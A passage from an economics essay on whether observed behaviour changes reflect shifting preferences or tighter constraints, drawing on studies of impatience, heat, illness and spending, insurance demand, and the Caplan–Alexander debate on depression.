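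The same problem affects tests for *present bias*, a special preference for the present over all later dates. Researchers look for it by asking people to choose between money today and money next week, and then between money next week and money the week after. Someone who needs 11% more to wait in the first case and nothing extra in the second appears present-biased. But a patient person who will spend 90 this week and 100 in each of the next two weeks would give the same answers.

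### Income and emergencies in Mali

Dean and Sautmann tested whether people's answers follow their finances in this way. In autumn 2012, surveyors made weekly visits to 1,013 poor households with young children in Bamako, the capital of Mali. Household members reported their income and spending, and for three consecutive weeks the household head made choices from the price lists. At each of these visits, the surveyors picked one of that week's choices at random and paid it out. The amounts were small (300 francs was worth about $0.60). Because the surveyors came back every week, later payments were no harder to collect than earlier ones.

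Dean and Sautmann compared each household with itself in other weeks, so lasting differences in patience between households could not affect the results. They measured impatience by the ratio of the later payment to the earlier one at which a person switched from choosing one to choosing the other. This ratio averaged about 4.7.

When a household's income was $100 higher than usual, the ratio fell by about 0.18. It fell by about 0.41 when the extra $100 came from sources the household had little control over, such as rent and formal transfers. In weeks when a household suffered an illness, a theft or damage to its property, the ratio rose by between 0.26 and 0.28. Households reported such events in a third of weeks. Measured impatience also fell when households saved more.

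Households in Mali were more impatient in weeks when they spent more, particularly on food and other necessities. Much of the extra spending went on things they couldn't put off, unlike in the example above, where the person who spends less this week is the one who needs money sooner. Dean and Sautmann call these events "preference shocks" because they make money more valuable to a household at a given level of spending. But they also point out that a repair bill acts much like a fall in income, since it leaves less money for everything else. In that sense, a "preference shock" of this kind changes the household's constraint.

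Another possibility is that week-to-week changes in people's patience caused the changes in their finances. Someone who became impatient might sell a possession or take on extra work to get money sooner. If so, measured impatience should be most closely related to income that households can control. But Dean and Sautmann found no clear relationship between impatience and income from work, and the strongest relationship was with income outside the household's control. They did not plan this comparison before collecting the data and describe it as exploratory.

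Their evidence doesn't rule out that losing money makes people less patient. Haushofer and Fehr (2014) argue that poverty causes stress and low mood, which may lead people to make short-sighted and cautious decisions. A theft could therefore affect a person's answers through both their budget and their state of mind.

Budgets also explain only a small part of the impatience that Dean and Sautmann measured. An extra $100 of income is more than three times what the median household received in a week, yet it lowered the ratio by only about 0.41, even when it came from sources outside the household's control. Spending on emergencies had a stronger effect, about 1.7 per $100 on the highest estimate, but the average emergency cost less than $20. A patient person with logarithmic utility would need 4.7 times as much to wait only if they were spending about a fifth of what they expected to spend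 next week. That can't be true of the average household week after week. Dean and Sautmann suggest that some people may have doubted they would get the later payment, and that others may have followed a simple rule, such as always taking the money today. Without the people who gave the same answer to every question, the median ratio was 1.75.

Dean and Sautmann list five earlier studies that found a link between people's finances and their measured patience, and three that did not. Even a study that finds no link may not have measured true patience. A household that can cover an emergency out of savings would also give steady answers, because the value of money to it hardly changes.

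### Choices about money and work around payday

One way to separate a shortage of cash from a change in patience is to ask people about something other than money, as Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) did in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*. They randomly assigned low-income American households to take an online survey before or after payday. The two groups should therefore have been equally patient on average, but they differed in their cash, bank savings and spending.

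People surveyed before payday behaved as if they were more present-biased when choosing between amounts of money at different dates, but not when choosing when to do a task that took effort. A shortage of cash can explain this difference, because it makes a dollar more valuable today without making a tedious task more tedious. If waiting for payday had made people care less about the future in general, they should also have been keener to put off the work.

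Carvalho and colleagues found no difference in risk-taking either, which is what we should expect from a shortage of cash when the stakes are small. Suppose the person who spends 90 this week can choose between 1 for certain and a coin toss that pays 2 or nothing. With logarithmic utility, the coin toss is worth 0.9945 to them, compared with 0.9950 to someone spending 100. So a shortage that raises the reward needed for waiting by 11% has almost no effect on how much a small gamble is worth to someone. Carvalho and colleagues also found no difference in tests of cognitive function or in the quality of decisions, so there is little sign that people were making more mistakes before payday.

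These results favour the explanation based on constraints, at least for ordinary paydays. But people know when payday is coming, and an unexpected loss might affect them differently. People in a drought may appear impatient simply because they need money for food, so *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* tested the effect of losing income in a laboratory. It still concluded that the loss raises measured impatience. If that is right, a sudden loss can change how people weigh the present against the future in a way that a predictable wait for wages does not.

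### Hot nights in Indonesia

A hot night should affect a person's budget much less than a theft or a late wage. Escobar Carias, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature's Toll on Decision-Making*, used the Indonesia Family Life Survey to study how temperature affects people's choices. The data, described in their 2022 working paper, *Heat and Economic Preferences*, came from more than 50,000 interviews in 2007–2008 and 2014–2015 with people aged 15 to 90. The study compared people who lived in similar climates but whose interviews happened to follow hotter or cooler nights. The average temperature at midnight was 23.6°C.

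The survey measured impatience and attitudes to risk with hypothetical questions. For impatience, interviewers offered a choice between a sum today and the same sum later, and then raised the later sum. About 62% of people fell into the most impatient group. For risk, interviewers first offered a choice between a certain sum and a coin toss that would pay that same sum or twice as much. The coin toss can't leave a person worse off, but 32% refused it. Escobar Carias and colleagues counted this as a violation of rational choice, and used later questions to measure risk aversion among those who had accepted.

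In the working paper, each extra degree at midnight raised the share of people in the most impatient group by 0.9 percentage points and the share refusing the coin toss by 1 point, but had no significant effect on risk aversion. The temperature on the night before the interview mattered more than the temperature on the day. Mathematics test scores also fell after hot nights, by 1.6% to 3.6% of a standard deviation per degree.

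Tighter budgets probably don't explain these results. If heat had affected people's answers by reducing their earnings, daytime temperatures should have mattered more, because most people work during the day. The effects were larger in poorer households, but this may be because they are less likely to have air conditioning, rather than because they were short of money. Escobar Carias and colleagues also found larger effects in areas where few people have air conditioning. The design doesn't rule out budgets altogether, because a hot night may come at the end of a hot week in which people lost work or spent more on keeping cool.

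Poor sleep fits the timing better, although the evidence for it changed between versions of the study. The working paper found no effect of heat on how long people said they had spent in bed, a crude measure of sleep. The published version points to worse sleep quality instead. In a summary of that version, *Hotter nights are disrupting sleep and hurting economic decisions*, Escobar Carias and colleagues report that people were about 11% more likely to have disturbed sleep if most nights in the past week had been hot. They describe the evidence for this mechanism as suggestive. Research elsewhere supports the link between heat and poor sleep. Hajdu (2023), in *Temperature exposure and sleep duration*, found that Hungarians slept about 12 minutes less when the temperature was above 25°C, and about 23 minutes less when this followed several other hot days.

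A tired person could choose differently because they make more mistakes or because they want different things. The fall in mathematics scores and the increase in refused coin tosses both suggest mistakes. Someone answering at random would refuse the coin toss half the time, more than the actual 32%, so careless answers would raise the number of refusals. People also looked less patient after hot nights, but simple carelessness can't explain that. Random answers would put at most half of people in the most impatient group, fewer than the actual 62%, so carelessness should have made people look more patient.

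Tired people might instead choose the simplest option, such as the certain sum or the money today. That would explain both increases, but it would be hard to distinguish from a temporary preference for certainty and immediate rewards. Researchers could learn more by asking people to reconsider their answers after a better night's sleep. Someone who had made a mistake should want to correct the original choice, whereas someone whose preferences had changed for a day might still think it was right given how they felt at the time.

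The finding that heat doesn't affect risk-taking also depends on how we interpret the refusals. Some people may value certainty so highly that they avoid any gamble, even one they can't lose. In that case heat did make people more cautious, but the researchers classified their caution as irrationality. Escobar Carias and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation but prefer their own, because people with lower cognitive scores were more likely to refuse the coin toss, while scores were not related to risk aversion among those who didn't refuse. They also controlled for religion, since many Indonesians are Muslim and Islam forbids gambling, and found that Muslims were not significantly more likely to refuse.

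### Hot rooms in Nairobi and Berkeley

A laboratory experiment can separate the immediate effect of heat from the effect of a bad night's sleep. In *Destructive Behavior, Judgment, and Economic Decision-Making Under Thermal Stress*, Almås, Auffhammer and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,015 students in Nairobi and 903 in Berkeley, California, to a hot or a cool room. The hot rooms averaged 31.3°C in Nairobi and 30.2°C in Berkeley, and the cool rooms were just under 22°C. Students waited 20 minutes before the tasks began, and the session lasted about an hour in total. Their choices determined their pay.

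In a survey after the experiment, 91% of the students asked in the hot room in Berkeley and 52% in Nairobi said it was too hot, and students in the hot rooms reported feeling less alert. But their willingness to take risks differed from that of students in the cool rooms by less than 1% of a standard deviation, and their patience by less than 1%. Almås and colleagues also found no increase in inconsistent choices and no decline in reasoning. *Destructive Behaviour, Judgement and Economic Decision-making under Thermal Stress*, the version they published in 2025, presents the lack of an effect on most economic decisions as its main finding.

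If heat at the time of the decision affected patience as much as a hot night appears to in Indonesia, the experiment would probably have detected it. Almås and colleagues calculated that 1,600 students would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16 standard deviations, and they recruited more than that. The Indonesian effect on impatience is about 0.02 standard deviations per degree, so a gap of 9 degrees would produce an effect of about 0.17 if the effect grew in proportion to temperature. However, the two studies measured patience in different ways.

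Because the researchers assigned rooms at random, neither tighter budgets nor poorer sleep could explain a difference between the groups. But this also means the experiment can't show what happens after a hot night, as the Economics Observatory notes in its overview of the research. It adds that an hour may be too short if the effects of heat build up over time. The two studies are therefore compatible, since sleeping in a hot room may make people less patient the next day even though sitting in one seems to have little effect on patience or risk-taking. The students were also younger than most of the Indonesians, and may have coped better with heat.

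Earlier laboratory studies found conflicting effects of heat on risk-taking. The Economics Observatory describes an experiment by Cheema and Patrick (2012) in which people gambled less in warmer conditions, and one by Wang (2017) in which they took more risks. Almås and colleagues note that laboratory studies of heat have generally had between 10 and 60 participants, so the null result from their larger study deserves more weight than most.

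The heat did change one kind of behaviour. In one task, students could destroy some of the vouchers that an anonymous partner had earned, and gained nothing by doing so. A computer also destroyed vouchers at random, so the partner couldn't tell who was responsible. In Nairobi, students destroyed 14% of their partner's earnings in the cool room and about 8 percentage points more in the hot room. Almås and colleagues had registered this test in advance, and the effect remained significant after they allowed for the number of outcomes tested. In Berkeley, however, students destroyed somewhat less in the hot room.

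The Nairobi sessions took place around a disputed presidential election. Students from the Luo ethnic group, which largely supported the losing candidate, destroyed 12% in the cool room and 27% in the hot room. Students from the president's group, the Kikuyu, did not destroy more in the hot room. Almås and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation from another experiment.

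A change in preferences explains the Nairobi result better than it explains any of the results on patience. Destroying vouchers earned the students no money, so budgets do not explain the result, and the students' reasoning did not get worse in the heat. An economist could still describe the result without any change in the underlying preference function. If heat makes an angry person value lashing out more, then heat and destruction are complements, as heat and ice cream are. On this account, the students' conditional preferences changed, and the comparison between Luo and Kikuyu students suggests that these preferences depend on political circumstances as well as temperature.

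### Years of unusual weather

Jaramillo, LaFave and Novak (2025) studied weather over years rather than hours. In *Extreme Weather Events Impact Risk Tolerance and Time Preferences*, they followed the same Indonesians between survey waves and found that each additional year of low rainfall made people more likely to be risk-averse and impatient. Because they compared people with themselves, the result can't be explained by less patient people living in drier places. But low rainfall can ruin harvests, and a farmer who has lost a harvest has good reason to want money now. After several dry years, the farmer may also have no savings left to cover a loss, and so have reason to avoid large risks. Tighter budgets could therefore explain the effect of a drought more easily than the effect of a hot night.

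Howden and Levin (2022) propose that people's willingness to take risks depends on what they learn from the weather. They studied 25,000 people in Indonesia and Mexico and found that people became less risk-averse as the average temperature and rainfall they had experienced over their lives increased. More variable temperatures in Indonesia, and more variable rainfall in Mexico, had the opposite effect. Howden and Levin had predicted this pattern from a model in which people use their experience to estimate how risky the climate is. Someone who comes to expect unpredictable weather already faces more risk than they thought, and may avoid taking on more. Their beliefs about the future could have changed while their preference function stayed the same.

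## Illness and the value of spending

People often spend less on everyday things when they fall ill. Illness can reduce their earnings and bring medical bills, which tightens their budget as a theft or a cold month does. It can also make spending less rewarding, since a walking holiday is worth little to someone who can't walk far. Economists have tried to measure how much each effect contributes, partly because the answer affects how much insurance a person would want.

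### Two explanations for the same fall

Let h be a person's health and c their spending on everything except medical care. Economists often write utility as

U = δ(h)·c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The number γ sets how quickly extra spending loses value as a person spends more. The function δ(h) sets how much spending is worth at each level of health (it has nothing to do with the discount factor, which economists also write as δ). The marginal utility of spending is then δ(h)·c^(−γ). A person spends until this equals λ, the marginal utility of money. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

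ln c = (ln δ(h) − ln λ)/γ

Suppose γ is 2 and an illness lowers δ by 10%. If the person has savings and good insurance, a short illness barely changes λ, and they cut their spending by about 5%. Now suppose the illness does not change δ, but the person has no savings and loses 5% of their income. They also cut their spending by 5%, and λ rises by about 11%. An economist who observes only their spending can work out the ratio of δ to λ, but not which of them changed.

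Because δ(h) is a fixed function of health, a person can keep one ranking of all combinations of health and spending before, during and after an illness, even though the fall in δ looks like a change of taste. In that ranking, health and spending are complements, as heat and ice cream are. Unlike the ice cream buyer, someone buying health insurance needs a ranking that covers both being well and being ill, because they have to decide while well how much money they will want when ill.

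The formula leaves out how bad it is to be ill. With γ equal to 2, utility is −δ/c, so a fall in δ on its own would raise utility. For illness to lower utility, we have to add a term g(h), which has no effect on what people buy, like g(T) in the ice cream example.

Using one δ for all spending is also a simplification. Illness may make travel less valuable and paid help more valuable, so δ for a person's total spending could rise or fall. Medical care nearly always becomes more valuable. The households in Mali that needed money sooner in weeks of illness may therefore have had the same kind of preferences as an American pensioner who eats out less when unwell.

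### Happiness among richer and poorer people

One way around the problem is to measure utility more directly, by asking people how happy they are. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013) did this in *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, using the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews Americans over 50 every two years. They measured utility by whether people said they had been happy for much of the past week, and health by how many chronic diseases they had, such as diabetes, heart disease and arthritis.

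Their method compares how much happiness richer and poorer people lose as their health declines. Suppose a poorer person spends 1 and a richer person spends 2, and γ is again 2. When both are healthy, with δ equal to 1, their utilities are −1 and −0.5. Illness lowers δ to 0.9, and the change in g(h) lowers each person's utility by 0.3, so their utilities become −1.2 and −0.75. The richer person loses more, 0.25 against 0.2, because illness reduces the enjoyment of spending, and they had more of it to lose. The gap between their utilities shrinks by 10%, the same percentage as δ, and g(h) does not affect the gap because it is the same for both.

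This works only if illness doesn't also change what people can spend. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore studied people who had health insurance and were not working, so illness could not cost them wages and an insurer paid most of their medical bills. They tried to hold resources fixed and attributed the whole change in the happiness gap to marginal utility, rather than dividing an observed fall in spending between changed preferences and changed constraints.

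Finkelstein and colleagues found that the gap narrowed. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases lowers the marginal utility of spending by 10% to 25%, compared with someone who has no chronic disease. With γ equal to 2 and λ fixed, that would lower spending by about 5% to 13%.

The result also depends on whether people use words like "happy" in the same way when they are ill. People who get used to an illness may lower their standards and call themselves happy in a state that would once have disappointed them. If richer and poorer people lower their standards equally, the gap between their answers stays the same and the result is unaffected. But if ill people use a narrower range of the scale, so that every difference in reported happiness shrinks by 10%, the gap between rich and poor also shrinks by 10%, even when money is worth as much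 to them as before. That would look the same as a 10% fall in δ in happiness data of this kind.

A yes-or-no question about happiness creates a further difficulty, although it probably biases the result against the finding. Suppose 90% of richer people and 80% of poorer people say they were happy, and illness lowers everyone's underlying mood by the same amount. If moods follow a bell curve and the drop is 0.3 standard deviations, the shares fall to about 84% and 71%. The gap grows from 10 points to 13 because more of the poorer people were close to the point at which they would answer no. An equal drop in mood would therefore make money look more valuable in illness, the opposite of what Finkelstein and colleagues found.

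Differences in the severity of illness could also matter. If three chronic diseases do more damage to a poor person than to a rich one, the poor person's happiness should fall further, which again would widen the gap. A researcher could test whether ill and healthy people use the happiness scale differently by asking both groups to rate the happiness of the same fictional characters. If ill people's ratings were closer together, some of the narrowing would come from how they use the scale.

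### Spending after a temporary illness

Blundell, Borella and colleagues (2024), in *Old Age Risks, Consumption, and Insurance*, used spending data rather than happiness scales. The data came from the same American survey and its questionnaire on household spending, and covered households over 65 between 2001 and 2013. People rated their own health on a five-point scale from poor to excellent, and the researchers used the ratings predicted by people's diagnoses and difficulties with everyday tasks. This removes changes in self-rated health that aren't accompanied by a change in those conditions.

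Blundell and colleagues' method relies on temporary changes in health and income. A lasting illness affects how long people expect to live and what they expect to earn, so it can change their spending for many reasons. An illness that passes within two years mostly doesn't affect those expectations, but it can change current spending by costing money or by changing what spending is worth. To find temporary changes, they looked for changes that reversed by the next interview. New temporary changes explain 31% of the variance of changes in health.

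They then needed to know how much less a household spends when it loses money but stays well. Temporary falls in income provide the answer, on the assumption that a dollar lost to a medical bill affects other spending exactly as a dollar of lost income does. The calculation has four steps:

1. When a household temporarily loses $100 of income, it spends $6.45 less on things other than medical care.
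2. When its health temporarily falls by one standard deviation, which is about 14% of the distance between "good" and "very good", it pays about $210 more in medical costs.
3. If those costs were the only problem, its other spending should fall by about $14.
4. Its other spending actually falls by $592, or 2.4%.

Blundell and colleagues attribute the unexplained remainder to marginal utility. On their exact figures, which use the medical prices of the time, resources account for 1.7% of the fall in spending and marginal utility for 98.3%. They made the same calculation for the poorest fifth of households, those with wealth below $75,000 (adjusted for household size). A one-standard-deviation fall in health is larger in this group and reduces their spending by 5.6%. Resources account for 5.9% of that reduction and marginal utility for 94.1%.

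The kinds of spending that people cut provide a separate check. If illness affected spending only by making people poorer, they should cut the same things as when they lose income. The table shows the estimated changes for all households. Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Spending | Income temporarily 10% lower | Health temporarily 0.1 points lower |
|---|---|---|
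| Food | −0.9% | −0.5% |
| Utilities | −1.0% | −0.4% |
| Car running costs | −1.0%* | −2.9%* |
| Leisure activities | −2.2%* | −4.3% |
| Clothing, personal care, house and garden | −0.2% | −4.0%* |

Someone who is unwell goes out less, drives less and buys fewer clothes, but still eats and heats the house. Losing income changes spending differently and has almost no effect on heating.

Blundell and colleagues also estimated how people in better and worse health divide the same total spending. People in worse health spend less of it on leisure and cars, and more on food, utilities, and the category that contains personal care and help with the house and garden. This fits the idea that illness makes trips less valuable and help more valuable. But it is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, where spending in that category falls sharply during a temporary illness. The difference may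 arise because the comparison of people with equal spending also includes lasting illness. For example, someone with arthritis might start paying a gardener, while someone with a bad back for two months might leave the gardening until they recover.

### Costs that the medical bills leave out

The figure of 98.3% is less precise than it sounds, because the 95% interval for the estimated fall in spending runs from almost nothing to nearly 5%. The marginal utility part alone is significant only at the 10% level. For the richer four-fifths of households, Blundell and colleagues found a significant fall in spending on luxuries but not in total spending. The evidence is clearer that resources, as they measured them, explain very little.

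Those resources include only what households pay towards their own medical care. Lost earnings could be another cost, but most people in the sample had retired, and Blundell and colleagues found almost no correlation between temporary changes in income and in health. Allowing for a correlation hardly changed their results. Other losses are harder to observe. If a spouse gives up paid work to provide care, the lost pay should appear in household income, but lost free time would not.

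A household cuts spending by $6.45 for each $100 it loses, so a loss of money could explain the whole $592 drop in spending only if the illness cost about $9,200. That is nearly a fifth of the average household's yearly income, for a small and temporary decline in health. Among the poorest fifth of households, the unrecorded costs would have to exceed a quarter of a year's income. Some unrecorded costs are likely, but costs this large are hard to believe.

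The split is nevertheless least convincing for the poorest households, who cut food and car costs both when they lose income and when they fall ill. Blundell and colleagues argue that cuts in different categories show the effect of marginal utility, but for this group the categories are much the same. The estimates for their spending on luxuries are too imprecise to help. The study also leaves out people on Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes, so it can't show how illness affects the budgets of many of the very poorest.

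Finkelstein and colleagues needed insurance to hold resources fixed, but the study's numbers show that it doesn't do so completely. A temporary fall in health of one standard deviation raised medical costs by 7% for all households and by 21%, or $536, for the poorest fifth. But if an uninsured cost is the same dollar amount for everyone, it hurts poorer people more and widens the happiness gap. It could produce the narrowing that Finkelstein and colleagues found only if richer people paid much more. They might, for instance by choosing expensive private care, but then part of the spending would be a choice.

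Blundell and colleagues point out that ill people may spend less because they need more time to do the same things, a possibility their model leaves out. Stigler and Becker would describe this as a rise in shadow prices. A museum visit that used to take an afternoon now takes a whole day and leaves the person exhausted. Because an enjoyable day out now takes more time and effort, the person has fewer of them. On this description, some of the remaining 98.3% reflects a tighter budget constraint. The study separates the effect of medical bills from the other effects of illness, but it has no data on time or effort that could be used to separate those other effects from each other.

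### Estimates that disagree

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about both the direction and the size of the effect. In *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status*, Viscusi and Evans (1990) asked chemical plant workers how much extra pay they would want for handling a more dangerous substance. The answers implied that money is worth less to a worker after an injury. A year later, the same economists studied how much consumers would pay to avoid minor injuries from household products. Those injuries affected people much as a loss of money would, with no sign of a change in marginal utility.

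Lillard and Weiss (1997), in *Uncertain Health and Survival*, inferred from how retired Americans saved and spent that consumption is worth more in illness, the opposite of what Finkelstein and colleagues later reported. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, asked older people with savings how they would divide money between hypothetical situations, including one in which they needed help with daily life. Many wanted a great deal of money for that situation, and the researchers concluded that this explains much of why older people hold on to their wealth.

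These results conflict only if illness has a single effect on the value of money. A person with a chest infection can't use a theatre ticket, while a person who can no longer wash or dress needs a carer and would give up most other spending to pay for a good one. Blundell and colleagues left medical costs out of consumption and studied changes that passed within two years, so their method would miss most of the demand for long-term care. What counts as consumption therefore affects whether illness appears to raise or lower the value of spending. A single δ for trips, groceries and carers would be an average, and it would differ between a broken leg and dementia.

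Economists still debate how to include health in models of insurance. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) points out that someone with a permanent injury may value a million dollars differently than they would have in good health. Standard theory often assumes that they value it the same, which the paper argues is a poor fit for life, health and disability insurance.

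### How much cover a person would want

Suppose a person has 100 to spend if they stay well and 80 if they fall ill, because illness costs them 20 in earnings. The chance of illness is 10%. An insurer offers cover at a fair price, which means a premium of 0.1 for each unit it pays out in illness. The person does best when one more unit of money is worth the same to them in either case:

δ·(spending when ill)^(−γ) = (spending when well)^(−γ)

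so spending when ill should be δ^(1/γ) times spending when well. The table gives the payout they would choose with γ equal to 2 and δ equal to 1 in good health.

| δ when ill | Payout they would choose | Spending when well | Spending when ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.7 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| 0.9 | 14.9 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| 1.1 | 24.8 | 97.5 | 102.3 |

If illness doesn't affect the value of spending, the person wants to replace everything they would lose. Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that δ falls by between 10% and 25%. A 10% fall reduces the cover the person wants by a quarter, and a 25% fall reduces it by two thirds. If the money would pay for a carer and δ rises by 10%, the person wants more to spend when ill than when well.

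An insurer or government that mistook the reason people spend less when ill could therefore offer the wrong cover. If people spend 5% less because they have lost income, they would gladly pay a fair premium to avoid the drop. But if they spend less because they don't feel like going out, a policy that restored their old spending would take money from them when they were well and could enjoy it, and return it when they were ill and couldn't.

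By contrast, Blundell and colleagues found that older Americans spend hardly any more on medical care when their income rises, but spend more when their health gets worse. They infer that most people already buy about as much care as they want, and that they want more when ill. A planner trying to maximise total utility would therefore give ill people more medical care and less of other things than healthy people.

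How badly off an ill person is depends partly on g(h), but the insurance they want depends on how much good another unit of money would do them. Blundell and colleagues compare this with a pension that pays out for as long as a person lives. People willingly buy one even though it pays more in total to those who live long, which nearly everyone would prefer to do. A planner who cared most about the worst-off might still give ill people extra money to compensate them for being ill. A person choosing for themselves at a fair price would buy that compensation only if the money could also do them more good in illness, as it can when it pays for a carer.

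## Low mood as preference, constraint or belief

A depressed person may stay in bed, miss work and stop seeing friends. As with physical illness, an economist can see what the person stopped doing but not why. The person may now care less about company and work. They may care just as much but need more effort to get up and talk to people. They may expect the evening to go badly or their work to achieve nothing. Or mood may be a forced good, like the afternoon heat, that complements company and work, so that an evening with friends is worth more to them in a good mood than in a bad one.

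### What would get the person out of bed

Suppose a salesperson earns 20 on a day that goes well and nothing on a day that goes badly. Getting up takes effort that counts as 10 against those earnings. In an ordinary mood they expect the day to go well, so they get up. Low mood could keep them in bed by making everything worth a third as much to them, by tripling the effort to 30, or by convincing them that the day has only a one in three chance of going well. The table shows what they would do in each case, assuming that escaping a fire is normally worth 1,000 to them.

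| What low mood changes | Usual pay of 20 | Triple pay | A fire | A guaranteed 20 | If they go to work anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is worth a third as much | Stays in bed | Gets up | Gets up | Stays in bed | The day is as flat as they expected |
| Effort costs three times as much | Stays in bed | Gets up | Gets up | Stays in bed | The day is worth the usual 20, but it exhausts them |
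| They expect one chance in three of success | Stays in bed | Gets up | Gets up | Gets up | The day goes better than they expected |

Guaranteed pay distinguishes the pessimist from the others because it removes the risk that worries the pessimist. But no offer of pay can distinguish between the cases in the first two rows. People weigh reward against effort, so dividing every reward by three has the same effect on their choices as multiplying every effort by three. To tell the two cases apart, an economist would have to ask people how the day felt or find a way to measure effort that doesn't rely on their choices.

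A narrower loss of interest is easier to detect. If a person has lost interest only in company, they will pay less than before for a friend to visit them at home, which takes them almost no effort. If effort is the problem, they will pay as much as before.

Treating low mood as a forced good gives the same predictions as the first row while the mood lasts. Let a successful day be worth 20·M, where M is 1 in ordinary spirits and one third in a low mood. Add a term g(M) for how good or bad the mood itself feels, since someone who stays in bed because they are depressed is usually still miserable. The person's preference function never changes, so they should go back to work when their mood recovers. They would also pay to recover, and part of what they would pay depends on g(M), which their choices about work don't reveal.

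### A threat as a test of preference

The best-known case for the first description is *The Economics of Szasz*, by the economist Bryan Caplan (2006). It uses consumer theory to restate the view of the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz that mental illness is a myth and a psychiatric diagnosis is a moral judgement. Physical illness shifts a person's budget constraint inwards, since someone with flu can't walk at their normal speed. Caplan argued that most mental illness leaves people's abilities unchanged and consists of extreme preferences, which few people share and which greatly affect the person's life. In his account, an alcoholic values drink unusually highly compared with family and career, and a person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) strongly dislikes work and likes variety.

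For doubtful cases, Caplan proposed the "Gun-to-the-Head Test". If a change in incentives alone can change what someone does, they could have acted differently all along and preferred not to. Threatening a paralysed man with a gun won't make him walk, but it would make most alcoholics stop drinking. Caplan noted that milder incentives also work. Demand for hard drugs falls when their price rises, and many heavy users of drugs and alcohol will stop for a moderate payment.

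In *The Depression Preference*, Caplan called depression the most convincing counter-example people offer him, since they doubt that anyone wants to be depressed. He replied that this confuses preferences with meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Many alcoholics would press a button that removed their craving, but while they have the craving, they prefer to drink. A depressed person would likewise rather have different preferences. Caplan also pointed to how fast people respond. A threat of divorce can make someone stop drinking today, whereas it would take time to make a diabetic less diabetic.

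The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has argued against Caplan's theory since *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (Alexander, 2015), which compares two people who behave alike. Alice has depression and ADHD. She calls in sick, can't concentrate and lies in bed after work. Bob is an executive who trains for marathons, but this week he has flu, so he goes home early, can't concentrate and lies in bed. Caplan's theory explains Alice's behaviour by a preference and Bob's by a constraint. Alexander objected that nothing in their behaviour supports the distinction, which comes from an assumption about causes. The causes may even be the same, since one theory of depression is that the immune system is sending the signals that make people rest during an infection.

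Caplan answered in 2020 that flu reduces the weight he can lift and also makes him not feel like lifting, whereas being sick of a job reduces only the desire to do it. Alexander thought this made flu count as an illness only on a technicality, because people with flu don't mind that they can bench-press less. They mind feeling too ill to go to work, and most of them would go if threatened with a gun.

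*Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (Alexander 2020) applies the test to migraine. Someone with a migraine lies in a dark room but would go to a loud party if the alternative were death, so the test classes migraine as a preference for dark rooms. In an example with invented numbers, Alice's wish to spend the weekend reading has a strength of 20 and her wish to attend her child's wedding has a strength of 100. A migraine gives her an urge of 200 to stay in her room, so she misses the wedding. A threat to her life, at 9,999, would make her attend, but she would be miserable there. Her response to the threat would show only that the urge from the migraine is weaker than 9,999, which nobody disputed.

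### What a response to incentives can show

By the same arithmetic, if getting up takes the salesperson three times the usual effort, they still get up for a fire, because the benefit of escaping is 1,000 and the effort of getting up is 30. Their constraint has changed, because the shadow price of getting up has risen, but Caplan's test would classify the change as a preference. The test can detect a higher shadow price only if it is so high that no incentive would get the person up.

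Caplan's own diagram of flu shows a person dividing 24 hours between walking and resting, with the illness slowing their walking. Suppose they usually walk 8 miles a day at 4 miles an hour, and flu cuts their speed to 2. Each mile now takes half an hour from their rest instead of a quarter, so they walk only 3 miles. At gunpoint they would walk all 8. Under the gunpoint test, the missing 5 miles therefore count as a matter of preference, although the diagram represents the illness as a tighter constraint.

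He could reply that no threat would make them walk 8 miles in two hours, so their speed really is constrained. That is true, but the dispute depends on whether the extra difficulty can be observed. Anyone can time a walk and see how much longer each mile takes, but no one can measure the effort of getting out of bed in the same way. If no threat could make a depressed person get up with only the usual effort, they face a constraint in the same sense as the slow walker, but an observer who counts only behaviour can't detect it.

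Caplan also argued that the two categories cover every case, since a person who does something either wanted to do it or had to. Consumer theory doesn't divide behaviour so neatly, because it counts prices as part of the constraint. Someone who gives up beef when its price triples may like it as much as ever, and didn't have to give it up, since they would still buy a steak if threatened with a gun.

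Alexander made a similar point in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* (2023), using examples in which difficulty increases by degrees. In one, he imagined that he can comfortably run 5 kilometres. When a demon threatens him, he manages 6, then 7, then 7.1, and collapses before 7.2. Caplan's test implies that he merely preferred not to run the first 7.1 kilometres and was unable to run any further. Alexander thought it obvious that the same difficulty was growing throughout. He proposed counting anything that makes an action hard and unpleasant as a real constraint, even if a large enough incentive can overcome it.

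He also explained migraine differently in 2023. His 2020 arithmetic treated it as an urge competing with Alice's goals, but he now wrote that people with and without migraines have the same preference for not being in pain, and those with migraines have to avoid bright light to satisfy it. This is household production again, since the preferences are the same but comfort is harder to produce. Both accounts predict that Alice misses the wedding and that she would go if threatened, so choosing between them requires grounds other than her behaviour.

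Some of the symptoms are constraints even by Caplan's standard. Depression can impair memory and concentration, and it often comes with insomnia, which threats make worse. Alexander objects that some depressed people choose death over continuing as they are, so the threat would not work on them. Kevin Corcoran, writing for Econlib in 2023, noted that Caplan had addressed this in a footnote, where he said that a failure to respond to incentives leaves open the possibility that behaviour is involuntary but does not imply it. Corcoran concluded that every result of the test is compatible with Caplan's view.

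He also found a hidden premise that whatever a person can do once under extreme duress, they can do at all times. Effort often gets harder to sustain the longer it goes on. Getting up for one fire might take a person 30 units of effort, while the tenth early start in a row takes 100. Being able to get up on any given day is therefore poor evidence that they could get up every day.

Caplan is right that incentives matter in practice if getting up is hard but possible. A depressed person may well keep an appointment because missing it would have serious consequences. But incentives can still work whichever row of the table has changed, so their effect doesn't show which one did. Caplan also observes that people respond at once, which shows that the action was available straight away but doesn't show how hard it was.

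### Wanting to feel different

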